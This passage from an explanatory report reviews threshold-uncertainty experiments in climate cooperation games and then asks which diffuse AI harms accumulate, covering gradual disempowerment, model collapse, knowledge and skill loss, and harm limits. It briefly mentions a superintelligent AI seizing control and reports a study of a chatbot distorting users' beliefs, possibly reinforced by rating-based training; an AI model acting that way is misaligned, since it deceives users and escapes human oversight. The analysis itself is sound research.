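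Players who did not know the threshold promised more but gave less. When the loss was known, the average proposal was 152 chips with a known threshold and 166 with an unknown one, but the average contribution fell from 151 chips to 77. 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged when they knew the threshold, while 82% gave less than they had pledged when they did not. Only 29% proposed 200 chips, the best total for the group. Questionnaire answers suggest this was because many players used proposals to encourage the others and thought a lower figure would be more believable.

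The average group contributed 77 chips, which is below even the lowest possible threshold, so it paid for some cuts but got no protection from catastrophe. Most players gave either nothing or their ten cheap chips.

### Narrowing the range

In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg tested the dividing line predicted by their model, a range of about 15.8 chips. They recruited 300 more students to play with three narrower ranges and reused the 2012 results for the known threshold and the widest range.

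| Threshold (chips) | Average proposal | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 152 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 117 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 18% | None |

When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid catastrophe had a 30 to 80% chance of avoiding it. They also had a harder problem than the groups with a known threshold, because ten players cannot split 155 chips equally and had no obvious way to decide who should give 16 and who 15. When the range was 140 to 160, catastrophe was certain in every group, since even the highest group total was only 139 chips.

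The outcomes changed more sharply than the players' behaviour. Average contributions fell by 24% when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. They fell by another 32% between the two widest ranges, where the model predicts no change. A group that gives 117 chips always fails when the threshold is at least 140, so a moderate drop in contributions was enough to turn frequent success into certain failure. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow range helps a great deal, but weaker evidence that people change strategy at one exact width.

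Even an uncertain threshold makes people contribute more than they would without one. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups gave an average of 49 chips when the game had no catastrophe, 77 when the threshold was uncertain, and 151 when it was known. With an uncertain threshold, a quarter of the players bought some of the expensive chips. Telling people that a threshold may exist could therefore reduce gradual damage even if it does not prevent the catastrophe. The figures for the two threshold versions match those from 2012, so only the data from the ten groups without a threshold appear to be new.

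### Ten rounds and unknown odds

Countries negotiate over decades and can see what others have done. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues used a longer game, based on one introduced in 2008 by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Each of six players has €40 and gives €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, seeing what the others give. If the group's total ends up below the threshold, everyone loses 90% of their remaining money.

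The 300 students played five versions. In the first, the threshold was €120. In two others, it could be anything from €0 to €240 in steps of €20, with known odds. Every value was equally likely in one of these, and values near €120 were more likely in the other. The last two versions created ambiguity, meaning that the players did not know the odds. In one, each student in the room changed the odds slightly by secretly choosing a colour. In the other, a student working alone in another room set the odds by distributing 50 balls over a grid, without knowing what the balls were for. The experimenters did not know the odds either.

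All ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. Each of the other versions also had ten groups. Two groups gave at least €120 when all threshold values were equally likely, and two did when values near €120 were more likely. Only one group did in one of the ambiguous versions, and none did in the other. Contributions were also lowest and most erratic in the ambiguous versions.

A group could cooperate and still give less than €120, because players who have given away most of their money have little left to protect. So when all threshold values were equally likely, a group's expected earnings were highest if it gave only €100 in total, even though that left a 54% chance of missing the threshold. When values near €120 were more likely, the best total was €120, so the eight groups that gave less did not give enough to maximise their expected earnings.

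Groups that did not know the threshold also depended more on high early contributions. In the version where one student set the odds alone, a group that gave €6 in the first round contributed €26 in total, and one that gave €14 contributed €118. Groups that knew the threshold made up for slow starts. With equally likely values or ambiguity, groups whose members gave similar amounts also gave more in total. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early action and fairness become very important when the threshold is uncertain. However, the experiment did not assign groups to start early or share equally, so generous players could explain both the high early contributions and the high totals. A direct effect has some support, since 31% of players said they had given less after seeing others give little.

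Uncertainty about the deadline affects cooperation differently from uncertainty about the threshold. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) told 246 participants the total they had to reach, but some groups did not know when the game would end. These groups gave more in the early rounds, and those that succeeded needed about eight rounds instead of ten. Their success rate did not rise, and it appeared to fall when the deadline was most uncertain. Some members also gave much more than others.

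### A warning halfway through

In the experiments described so far, players had the same information about the threshold throughout, but a real warning would reach people who had already been acting under great uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) recreated this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played the same ten-round game with $40 each. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these uncertain groups got a surprise message that narrowed the range.

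The table gives the results and the total that would have maximised each group's expected earnings. The final draw was random, so the last column gives the average chance that a group's contributions were enough.

| What players knew in the second half | Average contribution | Best total for the group | Groups giving at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | $120 | 90% | 90% |
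| $0 to $240, no warning | $101 | $107 | 30% | 42% |
| $84 to $156, wide warning | $109 | $156 | 40% | 38% |
| $108 to $132, narrow warning | $124 | $132 | 70% | 61% |

Groups that received the narrow warning gave significantly more in the second half than groups without a warning, while the wide warning made no significant difference. Whether the narrow warning also prevented catastrophes is less certain. With only ten groups in each version, the differences in success rates (70% versus 30%, and 61% versus 42%) could be due to chance. The groups that got the narrow warning had also given slightly more than the other groups facing an uncertain threshold before the warning arrived.

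The groups without a warning cooperated better than their success rate suggests, because they gave close to the best total, and even that total would have had only a 44% chance of being enough. Groups given the wide warning fell much further short of the best total. At $156, each player would have kept $14 for certain, but at the average total of $109 they could expect only about $9. After the narrow warning, $132 would have made the group safe and left each player with $18, yet only two of the ten groups gave that much. Barrett and Dannenberg's reasoning, applied to this game, implies that a player can gain by giving a little less than a full share if the range is wider than about $17. The narrow range was $24 wide, so players still had that incentive.

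Hurlstone and colleagues say that the narrow warning reduced uncertainty to "within 10%" of the threshold, and they also describe the earlier range of 145 to 155 chips as 10% uncertainty. Each range is a tenth as wide as the widest range in its own experiment. But as a share of the threshold, the narrow warning's range of $108 to $132 is plus or minus 10%, while 145 to 155 chips is plus or minus 3.3%. Plus or minus 10% of 150 chips would be 135 to 165, and all of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed when given that range. How precise a warning has to be depends on what players stand to lose and on the cost of cutting, so no single percentage applies in every case.

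Real warnings may not be precise enough to restore cooperation. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that the usual signals can have explanations other than an approaching threshold.

### When the warning brings bad news

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people had thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested such a warning online with 750 people in groups of five. The manuscript is on Hurlstone's website and does not seem to have appeared in a journal yet.

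Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each. The experiment used an easy threshold, averaging 100 tokens, and a demanding one, averaging 150. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only that it lay within 50 tokens of the average. Two further sets of groups started with the easy range of 50 to 150. Halfway through, one set learned that the threshold lay between 135 and 165, and the other learned that it lay between 145 and 155.

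When groups knew the demanding threshold exactly, 64% gave at least 150 tokens, compared with 28% when they knew only the range. After the two warnings, the figures were 28% and 36%, not significantly better than for groups that faced the demanding range from the start. The warned groups gave much more in the second half, but they had little time left. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had given 50 by the halfway point could reach 150 only if everyone gave the maximum in every remaining round.

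The warnings may have done more to keep groups from crossing the easier threshold. Without a warning, 80% of groups facing the easy range gave at least 100 tokens. After the warnings, about 90% and 100% did, but these differences could also be due to chance. If countries responded the same way, news of a climate threshold near 1.5°C might help them stay below 2°C without keeping them below 1.5°C.

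Groups that knew the demanding threshold exactly did not always meet it, probably because success was worth so little. Each player kept 10 tokens if the group met the threshold with equal shares and 4 if the group gave nothing and took the loss, a difference of only £3. With the easy threshold, players who succeeded kept 20 tokens, and every group that knew the threshold reached it.

Uncertainty did not lower contributions when the threshold was easy to reach. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier ten-round experiments. In their model, a fully cooperative group facing this range would give 119 tokens, more than the 100 it would give if it knew the threshold. Facing the demanding range, it would give 144, which means many groups would have fallen short of 150 even with perfect cooperation.

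Other experiments have also found mixed effects of moderate uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed earlier threshold games and found that contributions fell only when the range became far wider. Dannenberg and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Kotani and others in which moderate uncertainty could help, and a 2001 experiment by Suleiman and others in which uncertainty helped when the average threshold was high and hurt when it was low. The 2001 result is the opposite of the one in the new manuscript. The evidence that very wide uncertainty does harm is much more consistent.

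### Pledges and interim targets

When players know the threshold, they mainly need to agree on who will give what, and communication helps with that. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which groups that missed a known threshold of €120 had a 50% chance of losing everything. A computer made the first three rounds of contributions. In the unequal groups, it made half the players give the maximum and the other half give nothing, which left the second half richer. Without communication, 50% of equal groups and 20% of unequal groups reached the threshold. When players could pledge what they intended to give, 70% of equal groups and 60% of unequal groups reached it. Richer players used their pledges to show that they would make up the difference, and poorer players trusted them.

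All of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups exchanged proposals and pledges, including those in which catastrophe was certain, but communication helped groups much less when they did not know the threshold. This fits the theory, because a pledge is easier to believe when the player who made it gains by keeping it.

Pledges may be more useful if people renew them. In Hurlstone and colleagues' online experiment, pledges made at the start of the game did not predict a group's total contributions, but pledges made before the sixth round did. The researchers suggest pairing a precise climate warning with a requirement that countries submit new pledges. But players had seen five rounds of contributions before making the later pledges, so they may have been describing what their group was already doing. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, players lowered their second proposals towards what had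 proved feasible. A fair test of renewal would compare groups that renew their pledges with groups that do not, but every group in the online experiment renewed them.

An interim target gives people a reason to act early. In another experiment in the 2016 review, Milinski and others told some groups that they had to collect €60 by the fifth round as well as €120 by the tenth. If they missed the first target, they had a 20% chance in each later round of losing a tenth of their money. The share of poor groups that reached the final threshold rose from zero to 33%. In mixed groups of rich and poor players, it rose only from 60% to 67%, and rich groups always succeeded. Because missing the interim target carried a penalty, the experiment does not show whether a target alone would have helped.

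The experiments by Tavoni and Milinski both used known thresholds. An interim target might still help when the final threshold is unknown, because the group would know where the interim target is. But the group would have to enforce that target itself, because missing it would carry no natural penalty.

### Penalties and technology standards

Barrett and Dannenberg think countries should stop relying on fear of the threshold and change the incentives directly. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed outside. If a country would lose more from the trade restriction than it would save by staying out, it is better off joining, provided that enough others join too, because a restriction imposed by only a few countries would do it little harm.

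In the laboratory game, with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, a player whose group is making the full cut gains €8 by dropping all ten expensive chips. A penalty of more than €8 for giving fewer than 20 chips would remove that gain, and everyone making the full cut would become a Nash equilibrium without anyone learning where the threshold is. If the penalty were below €10, everyone giving nothing would also remain an equilibrium, so players would still need to trust the others to act.

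A treaty can also set a technology standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, so the standard can spread without penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg's example is MARPOL, a treaty that limited the oil that tankers released into the sea. However, a standard for each tanker does not cap the total amount of oil, just as an allowance for each farm does not cap the phosphorus in a lake.

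The case for trade penalties and technology standards rests on theory and past treaties, since none of the experiments in this section included either. We cannot tell from one successful treaty how much of its success came from trade restrictions, and Barrett and Dannenberg call climate change a more complex challenge. Countries that impose a trade penalty also lose trade, so they must be willing to accept that loss. Even so, penalties have an important advantage over better warnings, because governments can choose the size of a penalty but not how precisely scientists can locate a threshold.

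### From small games to real agreements

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums, with average earnings of about €13 in Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment. Governments have far more at stake, and they have expert advisers and years to negotiate. In the threshold games that allowed communication, players could send only anonymous, numerical messages, while negotiators can argue, bargain and link one issue to another. These differences could make cooperation easier for governments than it was in the experiments.

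Other differences could make cooperation harder outside the laboratory. In the experiments, the people who decide suffer any loss themselves within the hour, whereas much of the loss from climate change falls on people not yet born. The players also knew the range of possible thresholds and, in most versions, that every value in it was equally likely. Knowing the highest possible threshold gave them a total at which they would certainly be safe. Negotiators seldom have such a figure, and the low contributions under ambiguity suggest that its absence would make cooperation worse.

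The dividing line would also be less sharp if some positions of the threshold were more likely than others. The lab results therefore support the general prediction that groups in real agreements will find it easier to stay below a threshold when they know where it is, but they do not measure how much uncertainty a particular agreement could survive. Barrett and Dannenberg did not mention climate change to their students, so the prediction is no more specific to carbon dioxide than to their other examples, such as debris in orbit and antibiotic resistance.

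Cooperation also requires the loss to be likely enough. In Milinski's original game, players knew the threshold but could not communicate, and if their group missed it, they risked losing their remaining money. None of the groups reached the threshold when the risk was 10%, a tenth did when it was 50%, and half did when it was 90%. People who doubt that a loss will follow may therefore fail to cooperate even if they know the exact threshold.

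Most of these games also gave every player the same wealth and the same risk. Hurlstone and colleagues' 2016 review describes an experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and others that varied both, with a known threshold. When all players were equal, 88% of groups succeeded. When some were richer, 63% succeeded if everyone faced the same risk and 75% if the rich faced the higher risk. When the poor faced the higher risk, only 13% succeeded. Many real agreements resemble this last case, because the people who can best afford to cut a harm are often not those it threatens most.

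## Which diffuse harms from AI accumulate, and whether they have thresholds

Phosphorus is an obvious thing to measure in a lake, but it is less obvious what to measure when setting a limit on diffuse harm from AI. Some harms do not accumulate, such as a wrong answer from a chatbot that the user soon corrects. Others may build up as millions of people and companies hand over more of their work, writing or judgement to AI. For each of these, it matters what accumulates, whether there is evidence of a threshold rather than steady worsening, whether anyone would notice a crossing, and whether people could reverse it.

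*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a tipping point generically as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can significantly change its properties. Many definitions add that the change is abrupt and irreversible, but a change can have one of these features without the other. For example, a language can fade gradually over several generations and be permanently lost.

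### Small disruptions and a final shock

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most writing on existential risk from AI focuses on one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an *accumulative* hypothesis as an alternative. Under this hypothesis, smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken the systems that society relies on, until a shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

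Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into homes through connected appliances, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This is a thought experiment, not evidence that events would unfold this way. The real cases she cites are smaller cascades, such as trading errors that set off chains of automated trades and power-station failures that spread through a grid.

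In this hypothesis, the harm that accumulates is damage to resilience, which has no agreed unit. The hypothesis could also be true without a threshold at any particular level of damage. Suppose a society collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience, and the yearly chance of a shock larger than *s* is 1/*s*. The yearly risk of collapse is then 1% at a resilience of 100, 2% at 50, and 10% at 10. As resilience falls, the risk rises faster and faster but never jumps. Halting the damage at a resilience of 10 would still leave a 65% risk of collapse over a decade, so the society would also have to repair earlier damage to be safe.

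Kasirzadeh describes critical thresholds but leaves others to estimate their values, and she treats early warning signals as an open question. Some may object that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but she argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread, but not that they cause permanent collapse. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it makes the hypothesis more realistic. She calls for monitoring and simulations, and the hypothesis is hard to test until these exist.

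### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without a final shock. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If AI does the same work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose out to competitors that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil.

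These losses can reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they become more dependent on the state, even as it needs them less.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence, the quantity at stake, through measures such as labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular content that people create. These measures do not add up to one total, because nobody knows, for example, how large a fall in labour's share would matter as much as a doubling of AI-written laws.

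Kulveit and colleagues list the location of thresholds as an open research question. They come closest to identifying one in a simplified model of wages, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This collapse is a model result rather than an observation, and it concerns only wages, which are one part of influence. But it shows how a common measure could look reassuring until shortly before it falls sharply.

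Economic growth could hide a loss of human influence, because people might become richer while their decisions counted for less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might give up authority before they notice the decline. It also notes that the concept still needs a formal framework, even for military systems alone.

The claim that the loss would be permanent needs separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have little influence and no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss would be permanent because people would lose their means of correction along with their influence. A strike, for example, works only if the employer needs the workers. This would be a form of hysteresis, but the argument so far rests on reasoning and historical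 comparison.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that all humans would lose power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, so he expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that if AI systems are reliably aligned with what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position.

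Davidson also argues that people can respond to a gradual harm as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is a good reason to wait if the harm shows early and people can still undo it, but Kulveit and colleagues dispute that. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* adds that institutions may already serve people too poorly for such a response to work.

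Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise and resist, as they have with earlier technologies. The criticism is slightly overstated, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail. But neither work estimates how strong resistance would be, and whether a threshold exists can depend on that strength. The lake equation, for example, has no threshold if the lake sheds phosphorus slightly faster. Jedlička does not expect a smooth future even with resistance, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself provoke abrupt social conflict.

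### When language models learn from their own output

AI-written text is much easier to measure than influence. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. As people publish more AI-written text, later models learn from more of it. This can make models deteriorate over several generations, which is called *model collapse*.

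When models are trained on other models' output, rare content disappears first. If an expression appears in one of every 10,000 sentences, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that learns only from that sample will not produce the expression, and models trained on that model's output will not learn it either.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. They had the model write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated this up to a ninth generation. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on human text brought it down from 115 to 34. Later generations that saw only generated text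 did 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also got a random 10% of the human text, the damage was minor. The comparison is not quite clean, because those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five.

Later findings on model collapse seem to conflict but can both be right, because they concern different set-ups and different meanings of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoid collapse if developers keep the human text and add generated text to it, a finding that *Entropy Collapse* (2025) also relies on. Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even a small fraction of synthetic data does harm, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion can be enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) refers to earlier work that identified eight definitions of collapse, ranging from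 any loss of performance to the disappearance of rare cases.

As a simple example, suppose each generation has to learn one number, such as the average length of a sentence, from a sample of fixed size. Part of the sample is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous generation. Each generation inherits some of the previous generation's error and adds its own. The table gives the average squared error, with training on human text alone set at 1.

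| Share of fresh human text | Error after 10 generations | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 |
| None | 10 | Grows without limit |

If collapse means that the error grows forever, it happens only when there is no human text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly concludes that even 1% real data changes the outcome. If collapse means that the error has doubled, it begins when human text falls below about 29%. If it means any worsening, it begins with the first synthetic sentence. All three "thresholds" come from the same smooth curve. It would also be hard to distinguish 1% human text from none in an experiment with ten generations, although the long-run results differ completely.

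Now suppose developers keep all their data, and each generation adds one more sample of synthetic text. After ten generations, only 10% of the text is human, but the error is 1.5, compared with 4.6 in the table for the same share. The error never exceeds 1.65, even as the human share falls towards zero. The share of synthetic text is therefore a poor control variable on its own, because the damage also depends on whether developers keep the old data.

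Even when all the data is kept, the model is less accurate than one trained on the same amount of human text. A model that learned from ten samples of human text would have an error of only 0.1, so the nine synthetic samples have enlarged the dataset without adding information. Dohmatob and colleagues show that this kind of loss can stop larger datasets from improving the model. For example, if 1% of the text comes from a source whose average is off by 10, the overall average will be off by 0.1 however much text there is.

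Recent experiments mostly show steady worsening. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) describes retraining a model for ten generations on web text that was 10 to 90% synthetic. On the fitted curve, perplexity after ten generations rises by about 2% when 10% of the text is synthetic, by 57% at 50%, and more than fourfold at 90%. The curve accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of perplexity, which makes a large jump in this range unlikely. But its equation came from the paper's economic model and had no term that could represent a threshold.

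*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) does contain a threshold, which it borrows from the study of infectious disease. Contaminated text "infects" models, and infected models contaminate more text. Contamination spreads if the following number is above 1 and dies out if it is below:

R₀ = √( (β_D · β_M) / (r_D · r_M) )

Here the two βs are the rates at which contamination passes to datasets (D) and to models (M), and the two *r*s are the rates at which each is cleaned or replaced. If both βs are 0.3 and both *r*s are 0.2, R₀ is 1.5 and contamination spreads. Doubling both *r*s lowers R₀ to 0.75. R₀ was above 1 in all three scenarios that the paper derived from public data on AI-written text, though the paper describes them as illustrative.

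The accompanying experiment used 192 runs with GPT-2, a small, old language model. More synthetic text did more damage, and the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The paper describes this only as "qualitatively consistent" with a threshold, and a process without one could produce the same pattern. Each run followed a single chain of models, so the experiment did not test contamination between different models, which the threshold depends on.

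*Entropy Collapse* derives an exact threshold of 1/(1 − β), where β represents the supply of novelty. If β rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold doubles. The mathematics also implies an abrupt transition that may come without the usual early warning signals. These results hold within a particular class of models, which may not describe real AI development.

Developers have a good chance of noticing model collapse, because they can test each new model on human text they have set aside. An average score may miss the loss of rare cases, so they have to test those separately. A developer who still has the original text can train a new model from it, although Shumailov and colleagues call the defects in collapsed models irreversible. Clean data about the present would be harder to recover if nobody could tell new human writing from synthetic writing. That is probably why *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*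 found that detecting synthetic text had the most influence on its results.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) model a similar loss among people in a working paper, *AI, human cognition and knowledge collapse*. In their model, people who work something out for themselves solve their own problem and add a little to what everyone knows. AI can solve the problem without adding to this shared knowledge, so people make less effort and the shared knowledge shrinks. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises the model.

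A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can create a threshold. Suppose shared knowledge starts at 100 and a tenth of it goes out of date each year. If everyone keeps studying, people add 10 a year, which keeps it level. People learn more when there is more to build on, so the benefit of studying to each person is the level of shared knowledge multiplied by the share of problems that AI cannot solve for them. Each person studies only if this benefit is at least 30, enough to make up for the effort. When AI can solve 60% of problems, the benefit is 40 and everyone studies. Once AI can solve more than 70%, the benefit is less than 30 and everyone stops.

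Five years later, shared knowledge has fallen to 59. Limiting AI to 60% of problems again would not help, because studying is now worth only 24, so the limit would have to be below 49%. After twelve years, shared knowledge is down to 28, and studying is not worth its cost even without AI. As with the lake, the decline is harder to reverse than to prevent. People might also not notice they had crossed the threshold, since AI would be giving better answers than ever while shared knowledge shrank by a tenth a year.

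The collapse is this complete because everyone reacts the same way at the same point. If 60% of people would study no matter what AI could do, shared knowledge would settle at 60. Similarly, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model tips into a state of low knowledge only if people cut back their effort sharply enough when the reward for learning falls. In that case, more accurate AI can eventually leave people worse off.

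*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the result depends on it. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. If AI added 5 a year in the example, half of what people used to add, shared knowledge would not fall below 50. Its other objections are that the model divides knowledge into fixed types, that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that the proposed remedy is politically infeasible. The long record of false alarms is a reason for doubt, but it is weak evidence about whether this particular mechanism works.

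The same appraisal cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. This fits the first step of the mechanism, in which people contribute less. It does not show that programmers know less, and a single decline is not enough evidence to tell a gradual loss from the approach to a threshold.

### Skills and judgement

People may also lose abilities they stop using, though not every such loss is harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They are more concerned about AI use that distorts people's beliefs, replaces their value judgements or leads them to act against their values.

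Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to look for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At that rate, a hundred million conversations could still include tens of thousands of cases. In some conversations, users asked for ready-made romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more and sent them nearly unchanged.

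In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, because the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also rated the risky conversations more positively than average. Training models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage the harm rather than correct it. But the study looked at single conversations, so it could not follow one person's judgement over time or show whether the harm accumulates.

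The results of models of accumulated skill loss depend heavily on the assumed rate of loss. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, calculates how many years institutions have before their loss of capacity becomes irreversible. The main version assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year and that disuse causes a further 9% loss. Sahoo also tries rates from 2 or 3% up to 15%. Capacity halves in about 23 years at 3% a year, eight years at 8%, and four years at 15%. Sahoo supports the annual rates partly with studies that reported skill losses of 10% or more *per month*, but losing 10% a month would leave only 28% after a year. The calculated dates follow from the assumptions, so they aren't evidence that a point of no return exists.

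### Which thresholds have evidence behind them

None of this evidence shows a threshold as the record of Lake Veluwe does, where the lake changed suddenly and recovered late. Even that kind of evidence is disputed, and clear thresholds seem to be uncommon in ecology. The best-measured AI harm is model collapse, which is also the easiest to reverse. The harms that would matter most if they became permanent have no agreed control variable, so the failure to find a threshold could be due to a lack of data as easily as to harm that builds gradually.

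| Harm | What accumulates | Evidence of a threshold | Would a crossing show? | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of resilience | Damage to institutions, infrastructure and trust | Conjectured | Perhaps only when a shock arrives | Before the shock, by repairing the damage |
| Loss of human influence | Decisions and work that people hand over to AI | Conjectured, apart from a model of wages | Growth could hide it | Disputed |
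| Model collapse | Synthetic text in training data | Modelled, while experiments show steady worsening | Yes, if developers test on human text and rare cases | Yes, if they keep the original data |
| Loss of shared knowledge | A growing shortfall in what people contribute | Modelled | Probably late | Harder the longer it lasts |
| Loss of skills and judgement | Disuse and reliance on AI | Conjectured | Only if someone tests people without AI | Probably, while others can still teach the skill |

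## Setting and sharing a total limit on harm from AI

A regulator who wants to cap the phosphorus in a lake can measure the total in the water without knowing which farms it came from. Nobody can measure the skills or influence that people lose to AI in this way, so a cap on these diffuse harms would be difficult even if the threshold were known.

### What a regulator would need to know

Synthetic text in training data is the easiest of these harms to measure, but capping it would still require counting it across all companies and all copies of their models. Each company can count the words its own models produce. But users edit that text and mix it with their own, and people who download a model can run it without reporting to anyone. The companies would also have to agree on how much editing turns synthetic text into human text.

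A rate of harm is easier to measure than a total, but it can mislead because it can fall while the total rises. Suppose a developer halves the share of conversations in which its chatbot distorts users' beliefs, while the number of conversations grows tenfold. Five times as many conversations would then distort users' beliefs.

Each method of setting a limit also needs something more than a control variable and a count.

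| Method | What else it needs | Main obstacle for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing expected loss | Odds for each position of the threshold, the loss from crossing it, and the value of the activity | Nobody can defend the odds or the loss |
| Safety margin | An estimate of the threshold, its likely error, and an accepted chance of crossing | There is no estimate from which to subtract a margin |
| Safe minimum standard | The lowest total at which severe harm might begin, and the cost of stopping there | The lowest total could be one that society has already passed |
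| Planetary boundaries | A zone of uncertainty | Experts could name one, but others could hardly check it |

The planetary boundaries method needs the least data, because a panel of experts can give a range for almost anything. But with so little data behind the range, its cautious end might depend mostly on who sat on the panel. If a harm worsens steadily, as model collapse seems to, there is no threshold for any of these methods to find. A regulator would then have to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it, as regulators do for the cancer risk from radiation.

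Uncertainty about the true limit also reduces the total harm a regulator can permit. Suppose researchers did estimate a limit for some harm, and that σ, the measure of likely error in the fisheries formula, was 1. The true limit would then have about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the estimate. A regulator who accepted a 25% chance of exceeding the true limit could permit about 51% of the estimate, and one who accepted a 5% chance could permit about 19%. Research that cut σ to 0.5 would raise these figures to 71% and 44%, so companies that wanted a larger total would have a reason to pay for better measurement. The σ of 1 is an assumption, and the real value for a harm that nobody has measured could be much larger.

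### Thresholds in use today

In AI policy, a "threshold" usually means a trigger that people choose, so it is closer to a limit than to the point at which a lake turns murky. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds for risk, for a model's capabilities, and for the computing power used to train it. At the time, companies used capability thresholds to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and did not seem to use risk thresholds.

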